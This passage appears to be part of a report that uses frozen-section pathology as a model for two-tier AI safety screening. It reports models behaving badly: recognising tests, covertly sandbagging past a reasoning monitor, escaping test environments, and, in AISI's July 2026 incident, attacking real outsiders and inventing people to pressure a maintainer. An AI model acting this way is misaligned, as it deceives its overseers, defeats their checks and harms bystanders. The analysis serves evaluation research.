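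According to Albright and colleagues, the pathologist who makes the final diagnosis at the University of Iowa records whether it agrees with the frozen section, and classifies any disagreement as major or minor and as an error of sampling, interpretation or technique. Major disagreements go into the final report, with a note that the patient's doctor has been alerted. The department regularly reports errors to the pathologists who made them.

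The permanent sections also help locate the error, because they show whether the cancer was in a piece that was never frozen, deeper in the frozen block, or on the frozen slide all along. An AI developer could sort disagreements similarly by rereading the quick screen's transcripts. If the dangerous behaviour is already in them, that points to a bad judge, whereas behaviour that appears only in tasks the screen didn't include points to a bad choice of tasks.

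*Frozen Section Pathology* (Borczuk, Yantiss and colleagues, 2021) says a different pathologist should ideally make the comparison. The same precaution makes sense for AI models, because evaluators who know a model passed the quick screen may try less hard to draw out what it can do. The University of Toronto's *Pathology quality indicator guidelines* call for a comparison on every specimen, based on the specific question the pathologist had to answer.

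Borczuk and colleagues point out that no specific benchmarks exist for a laboratory's rates of error and deferral, which depend on its mix of cases. The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction in Surgical Pathology and Cytology* (2015) adds that a disagreement does not always mean the first diagnosis was wrong, since sometimes the second one is.

Laboratories can still compare their results with one another. *The value of monitoring frozen section-permanent section correlation data over time* (2006) covers 174 laboratories that reported every quarter to a College programme. On average, 1.36% of frozen section diagnoses did not match the permanent section, and pathologists deferred the diagnosis for 2.35%. (The equivalent figures in the ASCP summary were 2.7% and 3.1%.) The medians were 0.70% and 1.20%, so a minority of laboratories with high rates pulled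 up the averages.

Laboratories that stayed in the programme longer had lower rates of both disagreement and deferral. This is only weak evidence that monitoring helps, because the laboratories reported their own errors and those that stayed may have been more careful to begin with.

In *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction*, Dintzis, Raab and colleagues (2026) recommend that pathologists routinely review cases early enough to help the patient, but warn that reviews add work, can delay reports and may cause tension among colleagues. They advise focusing on learning instead of blame. That focus may be harder to keep at an AI company, where finding a missed danger could mean withdrawing a product.

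Even in pathology, the check sometimes fails. Albright and colleagues discuss whether to cut through the whole frozen block during the operation, which gives the surgeon the best answer available in time to act on it. But if a pathologist uses up an entire lymph node looking for a tiny cancer and misses it, no tissue remains for a later examination that could reveal the mistake.

### Models that nobody checks again

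A two-tier system for AI models often lacks this check by design, because the quick screen is meant to spare the developer a full evaluation of every model. OpenAI's planned deep dives and Google's full assessments of most new frontier models provide some protection, but a later version that passes the quick screen may never get a full evaluation.

This creates verification bias, an error in a test's measured accuracy that arises when only some of its results are checked against the reference standard. In the earlier example of 1,000 model versions, the screen flagged 25, left 92 grey and cleared 883. Suppose the developer runs the full evaluation on every flagged and grey version but none of the cleared ones, and the full evaluation is always correct.

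| | Among the 117 evaluated versions | Among all 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous versions that the screen cleared | 0 of 19 | 1 of 20 |
| Safe versions that the screen cleared | 0 of 98 | 882 of 980 |

The screen appears to miss no dangerous versions, though it misses 5% of them, and to clear no safe versions, though it clears 90%. The developer will easily spot the error about safe versions, because it knows it never evaluated any version the screen had cleared. The error about dangerous versions is harder to notice. Even if the screen had cleared 10 of the 20 dangerous versions, the developer would see only the other 10 and count no misses.

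### Checking a random sample

The obvious remedy is to fully evaluate some cleared models anyway. According to the College of American Pathologists, some pathology departments review up to 10% of their cases. If the developer does the same by picking 88 of the 883 cleared versions at random, it has about a one in ten chance of including the dangerous one.

The audit therefore has a nine in ten chance of missing the dangerous version. If the audit does find it, the developer will overestimate the problem. Each audited version stands for about ten cleared ones, so the developer would estimate that the screen had missed ten dangerous versions instead of one, and put its miss rate at about 35%. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but any single audit gives either zero or ten. To have a 95% chance of finding the dangerous version, the developer would have to evaluate 839 of the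 883.

The audit also causes more loss than it directly prevents. Using the losses from the earlier example, 88 evaluations add a loss of 176. They prevent an expected loss of about 90, because the sample has a 10% chance of including the dangerous version and the evaluation has a 90% chance of recognising it if it does. The audit is still useful for detecting a screen that has failed badly. If 30 of the cleared versions were dangerous, a random sample of 88 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

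The College reports evidence that targeted reviews find important errors more efficiently than random ones. Suppose the dangerous version has a 50% chance of being among the 100 cleared versions with the most suspicious scores. A developer that evaluates 60 of those 100 and 28 of the other 783 has about a 32% chance of including it, three times the chance with a purely random sample of the same size.

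If the developer chooses versions at random within each group, it can still estimate the total number of misses by counting each miss among the suspicious versions as 1.7 and each miss among the others as 28. Without the 28 evaluations of unsuspicious versions, the audit would depend on the screen's own ranking, and a model that fooled the screen completely would be near the bottom of that ranking.

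No developer is likely to run 88 extra full evaluations if each takes months of laboratory work. A company that releases a dozen models a year might manage one or two extra evaluations a year. Over several years it would build up a record of results, but by then both the models and the screen will have changed.

### How little a clean record proves

A developer can also test the screen on models that it already knows to be dangerous. If the screen misses a share *m* of dangerous models, and its errors are independent, the chance that it catches *n* of them in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

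(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten models, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.74, so the upper bound is 26%. A screen that misses 26% of dangerous models would still catch all ten about one time in twenty.

| Known dangerous models, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger samples, dividing three by the number of models gives nearly the same answer. Ten successes cannot rule out a miss rate of 26%, but this does not mean that the rate is probably that high. With one miss, the developer would need about 473 known dangerous models, instead of 300, to show that the miss rate is below 1%.

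If 2% of versions are dangerous, a developer would have to evaluate about 15,000 to find 300 dangerous ones. Those 300 would also have to be reasonably independent, because 300 versions of the same model with the same flaw are closer to one test case than to 300.

A large enough sample is much easier to get when the screen checks conversations instead of models. Suppose a probe clears a million conversations and people read 3,000 of them, chosen at random. If all 3,000 are harmless, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of the cleared conversations are dangerous. That could still leave almost 1,000 dangerous conversations, but the developer has measured a limit on what the probe misses and can repeat the measurement every week.

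All these calculations assume that the full evaluation is right. If a model hides an ability from both the screen and the full evaluation, their results will agree, and the developer will count the case as a success.

### Models with planted flaws

Researchers can also make their own test cases by training a known flaw into a model, then check whether an audit finds it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and does not disclose it when asked directly. To test the collection, they built an AI agent that investigates a model with a choice of auditing tools. The most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

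The agent's success varied greatly with how the researchers planted the flaw. Models that learned a behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and better training against detection made the audits harder. A detection rate measured on one kind of planted flaw may therefore be wrong for another, and nobody knows which kind a natural flaw would most resemble.

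The planted flaws themselves need checking. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a method that brings out hidden behaviour by retraining a limited number of a model's parameters. Before trying it on models from AuditBench, the researchers checked whether 13 of them really had their planted flaws. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and its rate had to exceed an ordinary model's by more than 20 percentage points, even after allowing for chance. Only 7 of the 13 passed.

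The method worked on all seven, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 35%. Bloom, the automated audit from the previous section, distinguished nine of ten altered models from the normal one, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%. Bloom's users had also told it which behaviour to look for.

Leaving out the six doubtful models was reasonable, because if an audit had found nothing in one of them, nobody could have said whether the audit had failed or there was little to find. But the remaining models showed their flaws most readily and are probably the easiest to catch, whereas a natural flaw might appear in one conversation in a thousand.

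There are other reasons to expect natural flaws to differ from planted ones. Researchers can plant only behaviours they have thought of, and they usually add each one with brief extra training on that behaviour alone. A natural flaw may develop gradually during the main training, alongside thousands of useful skills. Also, most planted flaws are bad habits, whereas developers' release policies mainly cover dangerous abilities.

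For abilities, a closer test is to take a model that a full evaluation has already found dangerous and train a copy to do badly on the quick screen. The developer knows the ability is there, so it can count how often the screen wrongly clears the copy. Here too, the result depends on how the model is made to do badly. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be overcautious, their check for unlikely answers caught at least 90% of the runs in which a model was overcautious on selected questions, but only 35% of those in which it was overcautious throughout.

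Planted flaws are therefore better at revealing that a screen is bad than at confirming that it works. If the screen misses a crude planted flaw, the developer has found a definite fault to fix, but a screen that catches every planted flaw may still miss a natural one.

### Shared records and later incidents

Developers could reach useful numbers sooner by pooling their results. The College's programme did this for 174 laboratories, but laboratories everywhere make frozen sections in much the same way. AI developers use different benchmarks, prompts and cut-offs, so one company's misses are little help in judging another's screen unless both run some of the same tests. Their models may also share flaws because they are trained in similar ways, which would make the pooled cases less independent than they look.

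Each entry in a shared record would need the quick-screen result, the amount of effort that went into elicitation, and the full evaluation result. The record would also have to include cases where the two tests agreed. If companies reported only their misses, nobody could calculate a miss rate, because the number of dangerous models the screens had caught would be unknown.

Companies have reasons to hold back such records. An account of a missed ability could embarrass the company and show attackers what a released model can do. Hospitals have some of the same reasons to under-report, and the College's figures came from the laboratories themselves. An outside body could check a sample of the entries, but only if companies gave it access to the models and the original results.

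Incidents after release provide evidence without relying on developers to volunteer it, but this evidence comes late and is hard to interpret. A dangerous model may cause no visible harm for years because nobody with bad intentions has used it skillfully. Suppose a cleared model has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 5% chance each year of causing an incident that investigators can trace to it. After a year without such an incident, the chance that the model is dangerous has fallen only to 0.095%.

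Incidents are more informative where attempts at misuse are common and the results are visible, as in cybersecurity. They are least informative about biological weapons, where attempts are rare and a single success could be a catastrophe. After an incident, the developer should review the model's quick screen results to find out why it passed, as a hospital would after missing a cancer.

### What a deferral rate reveals

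A developer needs a second test to measure how often its screen misses danger. But it can know the deferral rate, the share of models the screen leaves in the grey zone, from the first day just by counting them.

A deferral rate near zero can suggest overconfidence, because some cases in any realistic mix should be hard to call. It isn't proof, though, since pathologists in the *Five-year review* series deferred only 0.2% of cases and still made few recorded errors. A low rate is more worrying when the cases are known to be hard or when nobody checks the clear answers.

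A high deferral rate can mean that the tester is too cautious, that the cases are difficult, or that the test is poor. Borczuk and colleagues think a rate above 5% does not necessarily reflect badly on the pathologists. For example, some soft tissue tumours need special stains that are available only for the permanent section, so a laboratory may routinely defer them. Borczuk and colleagues recommend tracking deferrals by organ or type of case, which separates sensible deferrals from hesitant ones.

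The person reading the slide may matter too. *Fifth generation telepathology systems* describes ten pathologists who read slides through a remotely controlled microscope. Their deferral rates ranged from 4.8% to 21.3%, a wider spread than chance would explain, although some pathologists may have had harder cases.

Averages can mislead here as well. Ireland's National Histopathology QI Programme reports an average national deferral rate of 6.7% for 2024, but most of that comes from one hospital that deferred its only case. Pooling all cases gives about 18 deferrals in 1,165, or 1.5%. Among hospitals with at least 40 cases, the rate ranged from 0.9% to 6.1%.

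A deferral rate also means little without the error rate, because a tester can lower either one by raising the other. Imagine a pathologist with 100 cases, of which 90 are easy and 10 are so hard that the pathologist has only a 50% chance of getting each one right. Answering all 100 produces about five errors and no deferrals. Deferring the 10 hard ones produces no errors and a deferral rate of 10%. Someone who looked only at errors would think the pathologist had become more skilled, when the pathologist had only stopped answering the hard cases.

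In the 1,000-version example, the screen leaves 9.2% of versions in the grey zone, so the developer can skip most full evaluations. If it left 90% there, the developer would have to fully evaluate nearly every version. Leading AI models are already close to this situation on the first biological threshold, where quick tests can no longer rule out danger.

The developer should also track how often full evaluations find that grey versions are dangerous. In the example, 4.3% of grey versions are dangerous, compared with 0.1% of cleared ones, so a grey result indicates a higher risk. If grey versions turned out to be dangerous no more often than cleared ones, the developer could safely narrow the grey zone. It can make that comparison only if it has fully evaluated some of the versions it cleared.

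## Where does the comparison with pathology fail?

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a slice of tumour looks the same no matter what depends on the result. Developers therefore can't simply copy a hospital's system of checks. Some of the other differences between models and tissue only mean that developers should set different cut-offs, but others make it doubtful that a model is safe even if it passes the quick screen easily.

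### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may detect a safety test and behave better during it than it otherwise would. Freezing alters tissue, but the changes don't depend on which diagnosis someone wants. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel, because their software detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests.

By 2025, researchers had shown that leading models could often tell when they were being tested, and could imitate a weaker model's performance. Newer models mention tests more often. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage, and OpenAI published the results in Astra's system card. At one level of reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning showed that it recognised a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest level, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Astra rarely misbehaved,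 but Apollo did not consider this strong evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, because Astra had recognised so many of the tests and Apollo had only three days for testing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, met the same problem on a larger scale. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether a stuck model would attack people unconnected to the challenge, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the company's newer models did so in 1% or fewer.

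The researchers could not tell whether this large apparent improvement meant that the newer models were safer or just better at recognising the test. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it would respect its limits) in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. AISI gives a similar warning about its tests of whether models sabotage safety research.

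Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. In 89% of runs, Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that its tools were returning invented results, as another AI model was simulating the tools. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, and it might have been more careful with a real target. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence. In a real incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked people while wrongly stating that they were simulated.

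When a model recognises a safety test, a good result loses much of its value, but a bad result is still informative. Frozen sections are similar in that a "malignant" reading is more reliable than a "benign" one. But a pathologist who fears that a slice has missed the cancer can cut more slices, whereas running more tests of the same kind does not help if the model recognises them all.

### When a clear pass is the worst sign

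In the earlier example of 1,000 model versions, the screen flagged 15 of the 20 dangerous versions, left 4 grey and cleared 1. Suppose some of the dangerous versions recognise the screen and hide their abilities so well that the screen can't tell them from harmless ones, while the rest get the same results as before.

| Share of dangerous versions that hide | Chance that a cleared version is dangerous | Chance that a grey version is dangerous |
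|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 0.22% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 75% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

If one dangerous version in 20 hides, the risk among cleared versions reaches 0.22%, the lower cut-off for a full evaluation that catches 90% of dangerous models. The developer should then no longer release a version based on the screen alone. If more than about two-thirds hide, a cleared version is more likely to be dangerous than a grey one. The versions that hide would probably also be among the most capable, since it takes skill to recognise a test and fail it convincingly.

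These shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The kind of test a developer runs matters, because a model only has to behave well while someone is watching to pass a test of behaviour, but it has to give wrong answers on purpose, which is called sandbagging, to hide a dangerous ability.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could sandbag without getting caught. It told the model to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The monitor caught nearly all such questions for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's deliberate failures. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

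This is evidence that Astra can avoid detection, but not that it is inclined to. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on the multiple-choice questions and mentioned the monitor, but did not ask it to avoid detection, the monitor caught about as much as before. Some evidence also suggests that Astra's better behaviour is real. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%.

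A model can recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. That reasoning reveals less when the model can work out more without writing it down. AISI found that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could do so only for problems that take a person under 4 minutes.

### Does a cautious upper estimate solve the problem?

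OpenAI's written remedy for sandbagging is to use a conservative upper estimate of the model's score. This works well when a model openly refuses to answer, because the tester can count the refusals. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below the warning level of 80%. Counting every refusal as a right answer raised its score to 90%.

The adjustment can overstate a model's ability. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a forum post, argues that the adjustment explains the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores, and OpenAI also attributes most of the increase to safety training. An overestimate causes false alarms, which are acceptable for a model that will have the stronger safeguards anyway.

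Covert sandbagging is harder to adjust for because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. In OpenAI's experiment, a tester could have counted every deliberate mistake the monitor caught as correct, but this would have restored only about 2 of the 16 lost points, giving an estimate of about 71% when the true figure was 85%. To be certain of not underestimating a model, a tester would have to treat every wrong answer as deliberate, which would give every model a score of 100%.

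A developer can get a more useful estimate from related models. For its hardest biology tests, OpenAI also runs a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse, and in at least one case it reports the higher of the two scores. It could also use the previous model's score as a minimum. On a test of predicting which proteins bind to each other, Astra scored 0%, although GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Sandbagging could cause such a drop, but so could chance or a faulty test, and OpenAI has since retired the test. Both scores were below the warning level of 30%, so using the higher one would not have changed the result.

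Testers can also train a copy of the model on a few correct answers. The copy should improve quickly if the model already has the ability, but not otherwise. This takes longer than a quick screen, so it belongs in the full evaluation.

Using the upper estimate is therefore reasonable when testers already suspect a model of sandbagging. It gives little protection against sandbagging nobody has noticed, because testers would have no reason to use it. A developer could use it for every leading model, but then almost none would pass, and the screen would be useful only for finding danger.

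### No permanent section

Pathologists check the frozen section against the permanent section, which is a much better test but not a perfect one. By the earlier calculation, a laboratory that takes 20 random pieces from a tumour that is one-tenth cancer will miss the cancer 12% of the time. If both readings are wrong, the patient's later illness may reveal the error.

An AI developer's full evaluation is not always much better than its quick screen. The eight-week laboratory trial described earlier ended without a clear answer. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because longer runs, further training or different software could bring out more capability.

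Sometimes the scores used to judge a model are themselves doubtful. In one of the tests that OpenAI is retiring, a model designs DNA sequences that should bind strongly to certain proteins. Other AI models scored the designs by predicting binding, without laboratory measurements. OpenAI expects that as its models improve, it will become harder to tell whether a high score reflects a better grasp of biology or just imitation of the scoring models' mistakes.

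A fallible full evaluation is still useful if it makes different mistakes from the quick screen. But both could miss the same unsafe models if those models recognise both as tests, if the same AI judge scores both, or if both rely on what the model writes in its reasoning.

The next table shows the effect on 100 dangerous models. As in the earlier example, the screen flags 75, which the developer restricts, leaves 20 grey and clears 5. In both columns, the full evaluation would miss 10 of the 100. Its errors are independent of the screen's in the first column, while in the second they fall on models that the screen also failed to flag.

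| | Unrelated errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared models that the full evaluation would miss | 0.5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Grey models that it would miss | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Flagged models that it would miss | 7.5 of 75 | 0 of 75 |
| Dangerous models released if the developer evaluates only the grey ones | 7 | 10 |
| Dangerous models released if it evaluates the grey and cleared ones | 2.5 | 10 |
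| The screen's miss rate, as measured against the full evaluation | 5% | 0% |

Shared errors raise the two-tier miss rate from 7% to 10%. More seriously, they defeat the obvious remedy of sending the cleared models to full evaluation as well. That step cuts the miss rate to 2.5% when the errors are unrelated, but leaves it at 10% when they are shared, because the full evaluation also clears the unsafe models that the screen missed.

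The developer would also wrongly conclude from its records that the screen catches every dangerous model, when it actually misses 5% of them. Even if the developer gave every model both tests, and so avoided verification bias, it would find no dangerous models among those the screen had cleared.

Frozen and permanent sections can share errors as well. Both depend on which pieces of the tumour someone chose to examine, and a second pathologist who has seen the first reading may be inclined to agree with it. Laboratories reduce the problem by adding other methods, such as stains that mark particular proteins. A developer can likewise make its two tiers as different as possible. If the screen is a set of questions, the full evaluation could retrain the model, examine its internal activity or measure what people achieve with its help. The two tiers could still share errors, but an unsafe model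 would have to get past several different methods to pass.

### Tests that cause harm

Unlike a tumour on a slide, a model with tools and an internet connection can act. In July 2026, AISI challenged several models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It left internet access on and had the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off, to see what a capable attacker could do with the models. This was common practice at the time.

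AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that the models took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, then invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

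Such behaviour was not very rare for this model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. They began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed only on 28 July, when it saw unusual data leaving a test machine. Stopping everything then took about an hour.

The models in AISI's test already had internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models did escape from their test environment. Models have also been given internet access by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models entered other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had given them one.

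Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of these four cases and overlooked a batch that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two tiers. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. By the formula in the previous section, finding four out of four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%, and Anthropic already knew about all four when it ran the search. AISI has also been checking its past tests, and had scanned around 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

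Pathology has a version of this problem. Fresh tissue can carry live tuberculosis bacteria or hepatitis viruses, and freezing does not reliably kill them. The cryostat's blade can cut the user, and slicing can put infectious particles into the air. Laboratories disinfect the cryostat, and a pathologist may decline to freeze tissue that is probably infected.

In pathology, the quick frozen section carries most of the infection risk, because the formalin used for the permanent section kills most microbes. With AI models, the slower and more realistic tests tend to be riskier, because a model that works for days with real tools has far more opportunity to do harm than one that answers multiple-choice questions.

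A developer can include this harm in its cut-offs. Let *H* be the expected harm from running the full evaluation on a dangerous model, and assume again that the evaluation is always right. The evaluation now costs *c* + *pH* instead of *c*, so the formulas become:

lower cut-off = *c* ÷ (*M* − *H*)

upper cut-off = (*R* − *c*) ÷ (*R* + *H*)

With *M* = 1,000, *R* = 20 and *c* = 2 as before, and *H* = 10, the lower cut-off stays at about 0.2%, but the upper one falls from 90% to 60%. When a test is risky, a developer should therefore be more willing to restrict a model that is probably dangerous without running the test to confirm the danger, just as a pathologist may decline to freeze infected tissue.

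Better containment lowers *H*. AISI now requires a reason for allowing internet access in a test and is building monitors that can block a model's actions as they happen. AISI (2026) also says that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

Clear instructions help, but not enough to replace containment. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In a simulated test that AISI ran for Astra's system card, Astra attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 samples when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out internet access. Mythos 5 was less responsive to instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident with a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" in the model's notes on its earlier work, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

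A sealed imitation of the internet is safer for testing than the real one, but a model can more easily recognise it as an imitation. Evaluators who contain a model to prevent accidents may therefore learn less about how it behaves in the real world.

### Developers that grade themselves

Pathologists generally earn no more for a benign reading than for a malignant one, and they may face a complaint or a lawsuit if they miss a cancer. They aren't fully independent, since many work for the same hospital as the surgeon and laboratories report their own error rates. But nobody in the laboratory gains a product to sell when a tumour turns out to be harmless, as an AI developer does when its own screening finds a model safe.

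An AI developer usually designs the tests, runs them, interprets the results and then decides whether to release the model, all while competitors are releasing their own. This can distort both numbers in the decision. The company may count only part of the harm that others would suffer, as an earlier section explained. It may also underestimate the chance that the model is dangerous, because testers who stop early are likely to find less.

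A company also chooses which results to emphasise. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when the task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. In AISI's simulated challenges, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in almost a third of runs. The two results are compatible, because the tests were different and Astra usually treated AISI's as fake, but someone who read only the announcement would get a more favourable picture of Astra.

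The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* goes further. Its author has seen no convincing evidence that Astra is more aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and cannot rule out that Astra is faking. OpenAI's system card is more careful than the announcement. It warns that a zero rate on this test does not show that Astra would respect every limit in the real world, and it includes some of AISI's unflattering findings.

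Outside testers have often had little time. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. AISI did not finish testing how easily Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks with tools. Time is also short inside the companies. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, partly because long tasks on a network are hard to test in a day.

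A pathologist has even less time, about 20 minutes for a frozen section. But that limit protects the patient, who is under anaesthetic, and the lab also prepares a permanent section, whatever the frozen section shows. A three-day test before a launch comes with no guarantee that a fuller test will follow.

Outsiders can sometimes examine more after an incident. Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI is sharing the transcripts of its July incident with METR for an independent review, and Anthropic has also gathered transcripts of its own incidents for METR. Apollo wants to go further and embed outside evaluators in the companies.

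Evaluators embedded in a company do not have to start from nothing three days before a launch, and they can see results that the company would prefer not to emphasise. But unless a law guaranteed their access, they would need the company's permission to be there, and its executives would still decide whether to release a model.

Other industries have more experience correcting the lack of an independent examiner than any of the other differences from pathology. Adding one would not be enough, however, because a model that recognises tests can mislead an independent examiner too.

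### A diagnosis that goes out of date

Tissue embedded in wax stays as it was on the day of the operation. The patient may develop another tumour, but the diagnosis of the first does not become wrong when someone invents a new tool.

Unlike a tissue sample, an AI model can be put to new uses after it has been tested. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it updated the system card to cover "dots", agents that use Astra and run all the time. An agent that acts around the clock creates different risks from a model that answers when asked, even if the underlying model is the same. Customers can also connect a model to software that its developer never tested.

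Further training can change the model itself. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning by someone else might undo it. A company that has published a model's weights cannot prevent others from fine-tuning it.

In the 1,000-version example, the screen wrongly cleared one dangerous version and correctly cleared 882 safe ones. Suppose new tools make 1% of those 882 dangerous within a year. About nine more dangerous versions would then be in use, all of them correctly cleared at the time. A more accurate screen would not have stopped any of them, but a second test a few months later might. Anthropic's old six-month rule and Google's safety buffer are both attempts to deal with this problem.

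A release also affects far more people than an operation does. By the earlier calculation, even 30,000 test attempts without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of almost 1 in 10,000. If customers use the model ten million times a day, that rate would mean almost 1,000 failures a day. Unlike a misread slide, one failure can also lead to many others, because a user who finds a way around the model's safeguards can post it online for thousands of people to copy.

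In this respect, releasing a model is more like approving a drug than reading a frozen section. Rare side effects may not appear until many people have taken a drug, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval. The Institute for Security and Technology wants AI developers to take a similar approach, with gradual releases, live monitoring, incident procedures and repeated authorisation. It still considers testing before release necessary, but no longer thinks it should be the main control.

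### Which differences matter most?

More users mean a larger *M*, which lowers the cut-off for release. Tests that can do harm lower the cut-off for restricting a model without further evaluation. A developer with a product to sell has a conflict of interest and will tend to set its cut-offs too high, which outsiders can correct if they have enough access and authority. Despite these differences, the developer can still separate clear cases from unclear ones and send the unclear ones to a slower test.

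Change after release is more awkward, but it does not undermine the sorting either. A model that was an easy case in September may have been safe then, but the developer has to treat the result as temporary and test again when the model gets new tools. This is expensive, but it is clear what needs to be done. If the model's weights have been published, however, a later test can come too late to be useful.

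A more serious problem is that AI screening has no equivalent of the permanent section. Hospitals know roughly how often a "benign" frozen section reading is wrong because they can compare it with the more reliable permanent section. If a developer's full evaluation shares the screen's errors, the developer can't measure how many dangerous models the screen clears, so it has to guess whether the risk is above or below the lower cut-off.

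The most serious difference is that a model, unlike a tissue sample, may be able to recognize when it is being tested, so a case that looks easy may not be safe. If the most dangerous models are also the best at looking harmless, the two-tier design will skip detailed review for the models that most need it.

It is uncertain how far this has already happened. There is strong evidence that models recognise tests, which already makes good results on tests of behaviour less convincing. There is also evidence that a leading model can sandbag covertly when told to, but not that any model has done so on its own initiative to conceal a dangerous ability. A small model that recognises few tests and is poor at hiding anything can still be an easy case. For a leading model, a developer needs another kind of evidence, such as the results of retraining, before treating a low score on a dangerous-capability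 test as a clear pass.
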